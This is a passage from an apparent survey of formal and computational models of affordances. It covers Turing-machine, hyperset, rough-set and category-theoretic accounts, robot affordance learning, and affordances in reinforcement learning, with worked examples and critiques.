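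A two-state machine is enough to illustrate this. Its states are "empty" and "carrying", and its only symbol is a stone.

| State | Square | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Blank | Moves right | Empty |
| Empty | Stone | Erases the stone and moves right | Carrying |
| Carrying | Blank | Writes a stone and moves right | Empty |
| Carrying | Stone | Moves right | Carrying |

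Suppose the tape reads blank, stone, stone, blank, blank, and the machine starts at the left in the empty state. It passes the first square, picks up the stone on the second, carries it past the third and puts it down on the fourth. The tape now reads blank, blank, stone, stone, blank. A stone affords picking up when the machine is empty but only passing by when it is already carrying one, so the action depends on both the stone and the state.

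Wells called Turing's theory ecological because he took the machine's tape to represent part of the environment, whereas cognitive scientists have usually thought of it as a memory inside the head. Turing arrived at his machine by analysing a human clerk who calculates with pencil and paper. The machine's states correspond to the clerk's states of mind, and the tape corresponds to the paper. On this reading, Turing described an agent acting on an environment, and a Gibsonian could accept his theory without putting symbols in the perceiver's head.

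Wells is right about the clerk, but the model fits affordances less well than it fits arithmetic. Each configuration in the table leads to exactly one action, so Stoffregen's objection to Turvey, that affordances are what an animal can do rather than what it must do, applies here too. Turing's paper offers a remedy, since it also mentions "choice machines", whose configurations leave several moves open. A harder problem is that one internal state has to cover everything about the animal, including both its abilities and its needs. The state "carrying" describes what the machine is able to do, since its hands are full. Another machine might have the states "has a letter to post" and "has no letter to post", and its response to a postbox would then change with its needs. Koffka's demand character changes in this way, whereas on Gibson's view the affordance stays the same.

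Ecological psychologists can also object to the symbols in Wells's machine. A Turing machine uses a finite alphabet that someone has to choose before it starts. Gibson's optic array contains angles within angles with no lowest level, so whoever divides it into squares marked "stone" and "blank" has already done the perceiving. This is a good objection to the machine as a theory of perception, but it doesn't show that an algorithm cannot decide what is afforded. A finite description of the array may be precise enough for that, as a finite number of pixels is for judging a step.

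### Definitions that go in a circle

In 2007 Chemero and Turvey took nearly the opposite view to Wells. They thought the concepts of ecological psychology are irreducibly circular, because we define an affordance by reference to an animal's effectivity and the effectivity by reference to the affordance. They connected this circularity with the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who called a system complex if it has at least one model that no Turing machine can simulate. Rosen thought organisms were complex because their parts depend on one another in closed loops.

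Ordinary set theory cannot express such a circle, because one of its axioms forbids a set from containing itself, directly or through its members. Chemero and Turvey therefore proposed to use hypersets, for which the logician Peter Aczel had worked out a theory in the 1980s. Aczel replaced the axiom with one under which such sets exist. Let C be the climbability of some stairs and K a woman's capacity to climb them. We can then write:

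C = {stairs, K}

K = {woman, C}

If we keep substituting one line into the other, we get C = {stairs, {woman, {stairs, {woman, ...}}}}. No such C exists in ordinary set theory. With Aczel's axiom, exactly one pair of sets satisfies both lines, and we can draw it as a diagram in which C and K have arrows pointing at each other.

Hypersets show that a circular definition can be consistent. But if we remove the stairs and the woman, leaving C = {K} and K = {C}, Aczel's axiom makes C and K the same set, the one whose only member is itself. Circularity alone therefore cannot distinguish an affordance from an effectivity. The equations also don't determine whether anyone can climb anything, since they have a solution whether the woman is an athlete or bedridden.

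The circle also gives no support to the idea that affordances are beyond computers. The diagram for C and K has four points and four arrows, which a computer can easily store, and known algorithms decide whether two finite diagrams of this kind depict the same hyperset. Programmers write definitions that refer to themselves all the time. Someone who wants Rosen's conclusion would have to show that the loops in a living animal differ from these in a way that prevents simulation. (Stuart Kauffman and Andrea Roli have since claimed that set theory cannot apply to affordances at all.)

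The definitions also probably do not need to be circular. As with Chemero's formula, the circularity disappears if we establish the woman's ability independently of these stairs.

### When the data cannot tell two players apart

*Towards a Logic of Affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) returns to ordinary sets and adds a third term to Chemero's relation. It defines an affordance as a set of triples, each made up of an actor, an object and an environment. The triple (Robin, stick, park) belongs to the affordance of fetching if Robin, a dog, can fetch that stick in that park. The paper's stated aim is only to make it possible to reason about affordances, not to find out what they really are.

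Each actor, object and environment has a row of properties in a table. The affordance in the main example is dunking a ball. The table of actors gives height and agility, the table of objects gives diameter and weight, and the table of playgrounds records whether each is adapted for basketball, handball and soccer. These properties may not determine who can dunk. Two of the ten actors, a6 and a10, are 181 cm tall and have professional agility, but only a6 can dunk. Actor a10 may have a knee injury, which the table does not record.

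They handle such cases with rough sets, which Zdzisław Pawlak introduced in 1982. Suppose there is one ball, one playground and four of the actors, and that a3 can also dunk but a2 cannot.

| Actor | Height | Agility | Can dunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | 155 cm | Professional | No |
| a3 | 192 cm | High | Yes |
| a6 | 181 cm | Professional | Yes |
| a10 | 181 cm | Professional | No |

We first group actors with the same height and agility, which gives {a2}, {a3} and {a6, a10}. The lower approximation, {a3}, contains the actors who certainly can dunk because everyone in their group can. The upper approximation, {a3, a6, a10}, contains every actor whose group has at least one member who can dunk. Actor a2 is in neither set and so cannot dunk. The difference between the two sets is {a6, a10}, because we cannot tell from height and agility alone whether each of these actors can dunk. If we add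 a column for knee injuries, this group splits in two and both cases become certain.

"Certainly" is a strong word for the result about a3, which depends on nobody else in the table being 192 cm tall with high agility. If another player with the same recorded properties could not dunk, a3 would become a merely possible case, although nothing about a3 had changed. The method measures how well the chosen properties separate the recorded cases, not how likely anyone is to succeed.

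The same reasoning applies to all three terms at once. In the published tables, playgrounds e1 and e9 have identical rows. a6 can therefore certainly dunk a particular ball at e1 only if all four combinations of two actors and two playgrounds succeed. If any one combination fails, the dunk is only possible.

Gruszczyński and colleagues also define operators that apply to whole groups. One picks out the parks where some dog can fetch some stick, and another picks out the parks where every dog can fetch every stick. If there is at least one dog and one stick, the second condition implies the first. Other combinations can have implausible results. For example, the group of cats that resemble Koka, a former pet, but excluding Koka herself, has no certain members, because each cat in it resembles Koka, who isn't in it. Its lower approximation, which contains only certain members, is therefore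 empty. Any statement about every member of an empty set is true, so it follows that these cats chase every fish in every environment. They take this as a reason to concentrate on upper approximations.

Their paper defines the operators and proves how they relate, but leaves a full system of logic to future work. The result also depends heavily on the choice of columns. "Adapted for playing basketball" nearly states the affordance before any reasoning begins. They acknowledge that simpler properties, such as a flat surface and a hoop, could replace it, and say that the level of detail depends on the goal, whereas Gibson would have asked how the player sees the hoop.

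### Two ways round a square

*Reality of Affordances*, a 2024 paper by Ryuzo Hirota and colleagues, argues that affordances are both relations between an organism and its environment and resources that exist independently of the organism. It makes this argument using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies things through the mappings between them. The paper models an affordance as a "natural transformation", a systematic way of translating between two perspectives, which are called functors.

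A translation between two perspectives is "natural" if translating before or after a change gives the same result, for every change under consideration. Suppose a woman's eyes are 160 cm above the ground and she can climb steps of up to 80 cm. In one perspective, we measure a step's height in eye heights, so a 20 cm step has the value 0.125. In the other, we measure it as a share of the highest step she can climb, so the same step has the value 0.25. We translate from the first to the second by multiplying by two. If a builder doubles the height of the step, we can double 0.125 to get 0.25 and then translate, or translate first and then double 0.25. Both orders give 0.5.

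Naturality is a reasonable requirement, because a translation that gave different answers by different routes would be useless for guiding action. It also helps with the old dispute about relations and resources, since one translation rule can cover many steps and many changes, including steps that nobody has yet approached. But naturality alone doesn't determine the right rule. Multiplying by three instead of two would also satisfy it but give the wrong limit, so someone still has to find out how high the woman can step.

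The paper presents its approach as a potential answer to the limits of set theory, one that could prepare for a future theory of the "open-ended interplay between organisms and their environments". Gregoromichelaki and Mills (2025), in *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use*, cite it in support of a philosophy that treats processes, not static things, as basic. *Contextual affordances in context-aware autonomous systems* (Aguinaldo, 2023) has the more practical aim of a database that an autonomous system could query about its surroundings. It models the affordance relation with symmetric delta lenses, which connect two structured descriptions and translate a change in either one into a matching change in the other.

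### A robot that can ask for help

In computing, an ontology is a machine-readable vocabulary for a domain. More loosely, a program's ontology is the set of objects, properties and relations that its variables can express. *Agent-Exploitation Affordances* (Dussard, Clodic and Sarthou, 2026) offers a set of patterns for writing affordances into a robot's ontology. The simplest pattern is a statement with three parts: an agent, "has grasping affordance", and a mug. The robot's software adds this statement if the agent's capabilities match the mug's dispositions.

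Many actions need two objects. A knife has the disposition to cut and a tomato has the disposition to be cut, so the ontology adds a "dispositional match" to represent the pair. An agent that can handle both then has a cutting affordance towards the match. Earlier ontologies had parts of this approach. Daniel Beßler and colleagues built one in 2020 to answer questions such as what a given thing can be used with, but Dussard and colleagues found that it left out the agent. They judged that a 2018 pattern by Fumiaki Toyoshima and Adrien Barton included the agent's capabilities but could match only one thing with one other.

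Their own addition is to let another agent take the place of the tool. If a robot cannot cut a tomato but can talk to a human who can, the human and the tomato form a match, and the robot acquires a cutting affordance towards that match. The patterns can be chained. Suppose one agent can grasp a dirty knife and another can operate the dishwasher. A third agent that can talk to both has the affordance of getting the knife washed without touching the knife or the dishwasher. If it can talk to only one of them, that agent can pass the request to the other.

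A household robot could sensibly draw these conclusions, but they stretch the word "affordance". Whether the knife gets washed now depends on two other agents agreeing to help, and the patterns can represent that an agent is able to communicate but not that it is willing to help. The patterns also cannot represent two people lifting a heavy table that neither could lift alone, because both must act on the same object at the same time.

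Dussard and colleagues concede that storing affordances in a knowledge base conflicts with the anti-representational stance of most ecological psychologists. They answer that roboticists who extract features from images already build internal representations. This is true and justifies the engineering, but it is not evidence about how animals perceive. They have not yet tested the patterns on a working robot.

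### Which senses of formalising the models achieve

All of these models describe affordances, but they differ in whether they provide a procedure for deciding what is afforded.

| Model | Does it decide whether an action is afforded? | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Turvey's coalitions | No | The measurements and the limit |
| Greeno's situation theory | Only after someone has listed the conditions | The conditions, and whether they hold |
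| Steedman's planning logic | Yes, including for sequences of actions | The actions, their preconditions and effects, and the current facts |
| Wells's configurations | Yes, for the next move | The states, the symbols and the machine's table |
| Chemero and Turvey's hypersets | No | Everything except the circular structure |
| Gruszczyński and colleagues' rough sets | Yes for certain cases, with the others left open | The properties, and a record of who could do what |
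| *Reality of Affordances* | No | The two perspectives and the translation between them |
| Dussard and colleagues' patterns | Yes | The capabilities of the agents and the dispositions of the objects |

In Wells's model, a program can look up the next move in the machine's table, but whether a machine will ever reach a given state is undecidable in general, like whether a program will ever stop. The question of what an agent could eventually do, given unlimited time and tape, may therefore be undecidable. Steedman's building doesn't have this problem, because a finite number of doors gives a finite number of situations to search.

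None of the models is a theory of learning. The rough sets come closest, because a program can compute the approximations from recorded successes and failures and apply them to a new player whose row is already in the table. Steedman remarks that a cat can add affordances to its concept of a door with experience, but he gives no procedure for this.

Enumeration is easy within a fixed ontology. The dunking example has ten actors, six objects and ten playgrounds, so a program could check all 600 triples and print those that belong to the affordance. It would not print that a player could sit on the ball, because sitting is not among the actions in the model. Steedman saw the same limit in his own account, which restricts a door to the uses someone has already encountered, although a planner would ideally also find that it could be used as a table or a raft. He suggested generalising over kinds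 of things, such as flat movable objects. A program with the rule that large, flat, light things float and can carry a person could derive that a door would serve as a raft, even if nobody had listed that use, but its ontology would already have to include floating, carrying and the weight of the door.

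## Robots that learn affordances from the effects of their own actions

A robot can learn that balls roll without anyone writing a rule for it. It pushes a ball, records what happens, and then tries other movements and other objects. From these records it learns which actions produce which effects on which objects. When it later needs to make something roll, it looks for an object like the ones that rolled and repeats the movement that worked.

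The robot also has to learn which objects count as alike. In 2003 Paul Fitzpatrick and colleagues had a robot arm apply four actions to four objects, several times each. The robot learned that a bottle rolls at right angles to its long axis, while a toy car rolls along it. Şahin and colleagues point out that the robot did not link these results to the objects' visible features, so it could not predict anything about a new object. They make the same criticism of Alexander Stoytchev's robot, which told objects apart by their unique colours.

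### Effects, entities and behaviours

Şahin and colleagues designed their own formula so that a robot could generalise. They write an affordance as

(effect, (entity, behaviour))

The behaviour is a routine the robot can carry out, such as lifting with its right hand. The entity is whatever the robot perceives before acting. It can be an object or a whole scene, and can include the state of the robot's own body. The effect is the change the robot perceives afterwards. If the robot lifts a black can, it stores (lifted, (black can, lift with right hand)). "Black can" is our label for what the robot may store only as a long list of sensor readings.

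A robot can't predict anything from a single record of an object, a behaviour and its effect, so it has to merge records into classes. If lifting raises both a black can and a blue can, the robot can form the class "cans of any colour" and expect a green can to rise too. If it can lift a can with either hand, the two ways of lifting form a class of behaviours, and it can use its left hand when its right is full. Sometimes only specific pairs of object and behaviour are interchangeable. For example, the robot can get to the other side by walking along a road or swimming across a river, but not by walking across the river.

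All of this assumes that the robot can tell when two effects are the same. Lifting a blue can makes a blue blob rise in its camera image, and lifting a red can makes a red blob rise. Unless the robot already treats these as the same effect, it has no basis for putting the cans in one class. Şahin and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and leave it unresolved.

The formula describes an affordance from the perspective of the agent, such as the robot dog with its ball. It needs no term for the dog, because the same body produced all the records. Someone watching needs another term, since different animals can do different things:

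(effect, (agent, (entity, behaviour)))

An observer who has seen what several mice can do with a stone might group small creatures into a class and predict what a rat could do with the stone. From the perspective of the environment, the relation omits the entity and becomes (effect, (agent, behaviour)). If the environment is a single ball, its affordances include being pushed by a dog and thrown by a person. Şahin and colleagues include this perspective only to connect with the philosophical debate, and think it irrelevant to controlling a robot.

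Şahin and colleagues also propose using affordances for planning, grouped by their effects. STRIPS has separate entries for swimming and walking, whereas their scheme puts both under "traversed", so a robot that finds the road blocked can look up another way to get the same effect. In a 2009 follow-up, *Predicting future object states*, a robot learned rules of this kind from its own experience and used them to predict an object's next state.

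### A robot among boxes and balls

Şahin and colleagues tested part of their scheme on a wheeled robot in a room containing spheres, boxes and cylinders. A direction counted as traversable if no collision forced the robot to stop. The robot could therefore drive at a sphere, which would roll away, but not at a box.

The robot scanned the scene with a laser range finder. A program divided the image into a grid of 30 by 30 cells and measured 39 features in each, which gave 35,100 numbers. The robot made one of seven movements, from a sharp left turn to a sharp right turn, and checked from its own motion whether it had got through. After trying 2,000 random arrangements in simulation, it predicted the outcome correctly in about 95 per cent of 1,000 new ones. The researchers verified the results on the real robot.

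Only about 1 per cent of the 35,100 numbers mattered, and they came from the part of the image in the direction of movement. This fits Eleanor Gibson's account of learning, in which children narrow what they see down to the information that specifies an affordance, rather than adding knowledge to it.

In a second test, the robot faced a gap between two boxes, much like the gaps between walls that Warren and Whang's volunteers faced. Its judgements were correct, and the narrowest gap it accepted depended on its own width. But nothing in its program represented a gap, a width or its own body. An observer could describe its behaviour with a body-scaled ratio, but the robot had only learned which scans preceded a collision. Likewise, in experiments on people, a constant ratio in their judgements does not show that they measure the gap in units of their bodies.

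For the third test, the robot practised only with a cylinder lying on its side, which rolls away or blocks the path depending on how it is turned. It then judged shapes it had never touched. It was right about every box and upright cylinder, and about 83 per cent of spheres. The result for spheres is more informative, because a robot that treated everything unfamiliar as an obstacle would also have been right about the other two shapes.

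### Learning the odds

The same action on the same object doesn't always have the same effect. In *Modeling Affordances using Bayesian networks* (2007), Montesano, Lopes and colleagues had a humanoid robot learn a Bayesian network from its experience of handling objects. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows lead from each variable to the ones that depend on it, together with tables of probabilities. Here the variables are the robot's action, the object's features and the effects. An extended version of the paper appeared in 2008.

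Suppose a robot has tapped 20 balls, and 18 of them shot away. It has also tapped 20 boxes, of which 2 shot away, and grasped 20 balls, of which 6 slipped out and shot away. It can estimate the chance of an object shooting away as 0.9 for a tapped ball, 0.1 for a tapped box and 0.3 for a grasped ball. These three numbers answer several kinds of question:

- If the robot is 80 per cent sure that an object is a ball and otherwise takes it for a box, the chance that a tap will send it away is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74.
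- If it wants a ball to shoot away, it should tap the ball, because 0.9 is greater than 0.3.
- Suppose a third of the toys in a dark cupboard are balls and the rest are boxes. If the robot taps one and it shoots away, the chance that it was a ball is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.067), or about 82 per cent.
- If a ball shoots away from a person who was equally likely to tap it or grasp it, the chance that she tapped it is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent.

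The last calculation could help a robot imitate people, because the robot can use it to work out which of its own actions would have had the effect it saw.

The network also reduces the practice a robot needs by leaving out irrelevant features. With three actions, two shapes, three sizes and four colours, there are 72 combinations to learn about. Once the data show that colour makes no difference, only 18 remain. The early networks required each sensor reading to fall into one definite category, so noise could cause serious errors. Later versions allowed the robot to be unsure whether it was looking at a ball, as in the first calculation above.

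### Learning kinds of objects and actions together

Much of this work now uses neural networks. *Affordance-Based Manipulation Planning with Text Goals and Sim-to-Real Generalisation* (2026) describes several networks that predict the effects of actions, some over a sequence of steps, and adds a way to track individual objects in the predictions. In most earlier systems, however, the designer defined the actions.

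In *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (Kilic, Kartal and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm learns to sort both objects and its own actions into kinds. The arm first moves objects at random. A network then compresses a depth image of an object into a short string of zeros and ones, and does the same with a record of the arm's joint angles during a movement. It must predict from these two strings alone how the object's position, the force on the robot's wrist and the contact inside its gripper will change from moment to moment. If the string for objects had three digits, the network could distinguish at most eight kinds of object, so it would predict best by grouping objects that respond alike.

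Training a network to predict effects favors keeping only the information that makes a difference when this particular arm acts. For Davies-Barton and colleagues' autoencoders, by contrast, a carpet's pattern could be as useful as the height of the steps.

Training has two stages. The network first predicts only force and contact, which is enough to distinguish pushing an object from picking it up and placing it. It then predicts position as well, and learns to distinguish a push to the left from a push to the right. After training, a program lists the predicted effect of every kind of action on the object and searches for a sequence that takes the object to its goal. Because the predictions cover each moment of a movement, the robot can plan to stop a movement partway. If a full push moves a block 10 cm and the goal is 6 cm away, the robot can push for part of the usual time.

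When the robot encounters a new object, it tries a few actions and compares their effects with those predicted for each known class. It can therefore put two objects that look the same in different classes. In tests of moving and stacking objects on a table, the method planned more precisely than Diffusion Policy, an established method for learning robot movements. It also did better with new objects than a version of the method that relied on their appearance.

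### Success rates in 2026

Finding a part to grasp among clutter remains difficult. *Coupled Particle Filters for Robust Affordance Estimation* (2026) combines two estimators that look for different properties, so that they settle on regions with both. A trial succeeded if the robot could grasp and move the part it had chosen. The method succeeded in four of five trials on cluttered tabletops and three of five on cluttered shelves. Two learned systems did less well: Hands-as-Probes succeeded in two of five trials on tabletops and one of five on shelves, and HRP in two of five on each. With only ten trials per method, luck could account for much of the difference.

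Robots can also learn from people's actions. *AffordanceWAM* (2026) trains a network both to choose a robot's movements and to mark the places in an image where an interaction can happen. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, adding this second kind of training, the affordance training, raised the success rate from 57.3 to 63.7 per cent when the network learned only from robots. Adding videos of people raised it to 69.4 per cent. Without the affordance training, the same videos lowered it slightly, from 57.3 to 55.1 per cent. Human hands and robot grippers move differently, but both may need to grip a drawer by its handle, which could explain why the videos help only when the network also learns where to act.

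Still, an object can afford different actions to a person and a robot. A jar that fits a hand, for example, may be too wide for a gripper. *ART* (2026) addresses this by translating maps of where people can act on an object into maps for a particular robot. Its real-world test compared five methods in 2,400 trials of grasping, pushing, dragging and leaning, far more than the ten-trial comparison. All five methods used the same controller and success criteria, so the design isolates the effect of the affordance map.

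### Steering without a record

Behaviour-based robotics links sensors to motors through simple routines instead of building a central model of the surroundings. Robots designed this way were crossing cluttered rooms in the 1990s. Rodney Brooks, who helped found the approach, held that "the world is its own best model".

In *Ecological Robotics*, Duchon, Warren and Kaelbling (1995) applied Gibson's ideas about optic flow, the streaming of the optic array as an observer moves, to a robot with one camera that travelled at 4 cm per second. At a given angle to the direction of travel, a surface twice as far away streams past half as fast. The image of a cupboard 40 cm away and 30 degrees to the robot's left moves at 0.05 radians per second, while the image of a wall 80 cm away at the same angle on the right moves at 0.025. The robot steers through the middle of a gap without calculating any distances,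 by turning away from the side with the faster flow until the average flow on both sides is equal.

The robot had two emergency reflexes, one for darkness and one for collisions less than a second away. It wandered around an office and avoided hands that people suddenly put in its path. It had trouble with untextured chair backs and the dark spaces under tables, which produce no usable optical flow. By 1999 another group's robot had travelled at 20 cm per second for up to 26 minutes without a collision, using only the expansion of the flow.

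The robot could also play a kind of tag with a textured card. It turned towards whichever side showed more motion, chased the card if its image was shrinking and backed away if it was growing. It slowed as it closed in, following Lee's rule for braking. It caught the card in 70 per cent of chases but escaped in only 40 per cent of attempts. Adding a program to pick out the card from its background did not increase the number of successful chases. *Ecological Robotics*, a longer article by Duchon, Kaelbling and Warren from 1998, described two robots that steered solely by optic flow.

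This approach applies to legged robots as well as wheeled ones. *Systematizing Gibsonian affordances in robotics* (Roberts, Miracchi and Koditschek, 2019) studies legged robots whose controllers react to terrain features with little or no processing. Such a controller can exploit an affordance without containing a statement that the affordance exists.

But a robot that only balances flow will avoid a beach ball as it would a box of the same size, because both produce similar flow. Şahin and colleagues' robot could learn to drive through the ball, since its records included what happened on contact. The flow-balancing robot also learns nothing about its own limits. *Learning the affordance landscape for visually guided steering* suggests how it could, using a model agent that steers by reducing its heading error and can adjust how sharply it responds. By trying different settings, the agent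 learns which ones keep it under control given its noisy movements and limited acceleration. It doesn't need a map of the room for this, but it does have to remember which settings worked.

### Chemero and Turvey's reply

Chemero and Turvey's 2007 hyperset paper replied to Şahin and colleagues in the same journal issue. Chemero and Turvey argued that treating affordances as representations inside the robot gives up direct perception and separates the animal from its environment. They thought the result was scarcely recognisable as an account of affordances, and also unnecessary, because roboticists had already used Gibson's own notion successfully.

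Şahin and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They held that Gibson opposed general-purpose models of the world, from which an animal would have to infer what it can do. Their robot instead stores relations between effects, entities and behaviours, which they considered compatible with Gibson's view.

An example from Şahin and colleagues' paper shows why Chemero and Turvey are right about what an affordance is. If someone glues a red ball to a table, the ball immediately stops being rollable, but a robot that has learned that balls roll still has it recorded as rollable. That record is now false, which an affordance can't be, so the robot stores knowledge about affordances rather than the affordances themselves. Şahin and colleagues propose a second system to learn exceptions like the glued ball.

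Whether that knowledge rules out direct perception depends on how the robot uses it. When the wheeled robot classifies a scan as passable or impassable, it responds to a pattern in front of it, and an ecological psychologist could call this attunement. When a planner looks up "traversed" and chooses a river that is out of sight, it relies on a representation. Zech, Haller and colleagues (2017) surveyed computational models of affordances in robotics and thought it difficult to say whether such models could ever satisfy Gibson's requirement of direct perception. An engineer who wants a robot to fetch something from the next room does not need to meet that requirement.

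### What the designer still supplies

*Contextual Affordances for Safe Exploration in Robotic Scenarios* (Ye, Sandoval and colleagues, 2024) repeats a useful division of robots by what they know at the start. Some look up affordances in a ready-made database, some have partial knowledge from similar cases, and some begin with no affordances, though even these start with a good deal else. The paper's own simulated cleaning robot learns from rewards, but the experimenters supplied its information about which actions would fail.

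| System | Features of the object or scene | Actions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duchon and colleagues | Optic flow, chosen by the designers | Control rules written by the designers | Not recorded |
| Şahin and colleagues | 39 supplied measurements per cell, from which the robot learns which matter | Seven supplied movements | Success or failure, defined by the designers |
| Montesano and colleagues | Supplied, with their relevance learned | Supplied | Supplied kinds of measurement, with their probabilities learned |
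| Kilic and colleagues | Learned from depth images | Kinds of action learned from random movements | Changes in position, force and contact, measured without preset categories |

The network in the last row largely solves Şahin and colleagues' chicken-and-egg problem. It predicts the measurements directly, so it doesn't have to sort effects into classes before it can sort objects and actions.

However, the designers still decide how similar two effects are. During training, the network reduces the average squared difference between the predicted and actual measurements. If position is in metres and force in newtons, an error of 10 cm counts as 0.01 and an error of one newton counts as 1. Unless someone rescales the measurements, the network will treat two objects that feel different as less alike than two that end up in different places. The designers also choose the number of binary digits,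 which sets the maximum number of kinds the robot can distinguish.

An effect isn't good or bad for a robot just because the robot can predict it. Şahin and colleagues describe two early systems that tried to include this kind of value. One, by Ignasi Cos-Aguilera and colleagues, evaluated an action by how it changed internal variables that represented the robot's needs. The other, by Karl MacDorman, sorted things into categories such as tasty and poisonous. Both come closer to Gibson's "for good or ill", although the designers chose the needs and the categories.

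A robot can also learn only the affordances whose effects its sensors can detect. Kilic and colleagues' robot can discover that a cup slides, lifts and stacks, because these effects change the cup's position or the forces on the arm, but it could never discover from those measurements that the cup keeps tea warm.

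## Affordances in reinforcement learning

A robot that can predict the effects of its movements still has no reason to prefer one effect to another. Reinforcement learning adds numerical rewards, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring more of them. Researchers usually describe its task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states (such as the places a robot can be in), actions, rewards, and the probabilities of reaching each possible next state after a given action in a given state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and as 0.81 if two steps later. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function estimates the total discounted reward that will follow from a given state.

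In reinforcement learning, every action is normally available in every state, so a planner wastes time considering actions such as driving into a wall. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed et al., 2020) uses affordances to exclude such actions.

### Intents

Their definition starts from what they call an action's intent, which gives, for each state, the probabilities of the next states the action is meant to produce. A state-action pair counts as an affordance if the real probabilities are within a chosen distance ε of the intended ones. The distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have no possible outcome in common.

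Suppose a robot lives in a ring of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and can move left or right. A barrier separates cells 5 and 1. Everywhere else, a move takes the robot to the next cell with probability 0.8 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.2, because its wheels sometimes slip. The intent of each action is to reach the neighbouring cell with certainty. Where there is no barrier, the distance is ½(|1 − 0.8| + |0 − 0.2|), or 0.2. When the robot tries to cross the barrier, it always stays where it is, so the distance is ½(1 + 1), or 1.

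There are ten cell-action pairs. With a tolerance ε of 0.3, eight are affordances, all except moving left from cell 1 and moving right from cell 5. With a tolerance of 0.1, none are. With a tolerance of 1, all ten are, including the two that never work. By choosing ε, the designer therefore decides how often an action may fail and still be called possible. Most of the philosophical definitions left that question open.

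The definition makes affordances relative to the agent, although it has no term for the agent's body. If worn wheels raise the chance of slipping to 0.4, no cell affords movement at a tolerance of 0.3, even though the ring has not changed.

Khetarpal and colleagues also keep intents separate from rewards. In their example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent about to go to bed, who would get a negative reward from drinking it. Gibson similarly said that a postbox affords mailing to people who have no letter to post.

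### The cost of planning with fewer actions

Leaving out actions speeds up planning. Khetarpal and colleagues tested this with value iteration, a standard method that keeps updating the value of each state until the values settle. They used mazes from 7 to 25 cells wide in which half of all moves failed. Planning with affordances took significantly less time, especially in mazes more than 15 cells wide.

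The risk is that the resulting plans are worse. Khetarpal and colleagues proved two limits on how much worse they can be. The first concerns an agent that plans as if every action had its intended outcome. Compared with the best possible policy, it loses at most

2εγR / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward. In this formula, ε is the largest sum of absolute differences, without the halving, so an open passage in the ring contributes 0.4. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit for such passages is 72. But no policy in the ring can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10, so this limit gives no information. It would only become informative if the wheels slipped less than about 3 per cent of the time.

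The actual loss can be far smaller. If the robot starts in cell 1 and receives a single reward for reaching cell 5, it should keep moving right whether or not its wheels slip. Planning with the intents then causes no loss.

The second limit covers an agent that plans only with afforded actions and estimates their transition probabilities from data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is no more than

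2R / (1 − γ)² × (2γε + √(log(2AP/δ) / 2n))

Here n is the amount of data, A is the number of afforded pairs, and P is the number of policies that could be the best. The first term in the brackets reflects how inaccurate the intents are, and the second reflects how little data the agent has. Removing actions reduces A and P, which shrinks the second term. In the ring, A falls from ten to eight and P from 32 to 8, which reduces the second term by less than a tenth when δ = 0.05. In an open grid of 361 cells, cutting four actions to two in every cell would reduce it by nearly 30 per cent.

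Khetarpal and colleagues found the trade-off this formula suggests. They had an agent learn about a maze 19 cells wide from random sequences of ten actions, with moves more reliable in some cells than in others. With 25 to 200 sequences, the agent planned best with an intermediate tolerance. A stricter tolerance removed too many useful actions, and a looser one kept too many poorly estimated actions. With more data, larger sets of affordances worked better.

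But the limits give little protection against losing a useful action. Suppose the wheels never slip and the robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it begins in cell 1. The best policy is to push against the barrier forever, which is worth 10. Since that action is not an affordance, the robot has to shuttle between cells 1 and 2 instead, earning a reward on every other step for a total of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. The intents of the eight remaining pairs match reality, so if ε covered only those pairs, both limits would wrongly imply no loss, given enough data. ε therefore has to cover the excluded pairs too, but then it takes its highest possible value and the limits are useless.

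A designer who foresaw the problem could add the intent of staying put. At a tolerance of 0.3, the only pairs in the ring that satisfy this intent are the two moves against the barrier.

### Learning which actions are afforded

An agent can also learn its affordances. Khetarpal and colleagues trained a small neural network in a square world with a wall across the middle, where the agent could move in any direction up to a maximum distance. The network learned to predict whether a movement from a given position would fulfil each of four intents, such as moving to the right. When there was a wall immediately to the agent's right, the network correctly predicted that no movement would take it in that direction.

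They then trained a second network, using only the movements that the first network classified as able to fulfil an intent, to predict where the agent would end up. A network trained on all the data had to model both free movement and collisions. Given a longer movement towards the wall than any in its training data, it predicted that the agent would pass through the wall. The restricted system rejected this movement before making a prediction. For an equally long movement away from the wall, all five restricted networks made reasonable predictions, but only one of the five networks trained on all the data did.

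Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, extended the definition to options, which are routines of several steps with rules for when they may start and stop. The intent of an option covers the whole sequence of states and actions, though they expected most useful intents to concern where the option ends. They tested this on a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger in a grid of 25 squares and drops them off elsewhere. The 500 states and 75 options gave 37,500 pairs to learn about. They cut these by hand to 4,000, keeping only pick-ups and drop-offs at the four possible destinations, and the taxi learned from much less data. A network that learned the affordances during training reduced the set further, to 2,000.

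When the model learned about all 37,500 pairs and only planning was limited to the 4,000, the taxi's success rate did not improve. In this test, the benefit came from learning accurately about a few options rather than from having fewer to choose between.

### Affordances as predictions

Graves, Günther and Luo (2020), in *Affordance as general value function*, made a rival proposal that needs neither intents nor a tolerance. An ordinary value function predicts reward. A general value function can predict the total of any numerical signal, such as seconds, jolts or collisions, that an agent will accumulate if it follows a particular policy. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the next values of the signal, the function gives the average of

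c₁ + γ₁c₂ + γ₁γ₂c₃ + …

where each γ combines the discount with the chance that the policy is still running. Graves and colleagues define an affordance as an option together with a prediction of this kind about it.

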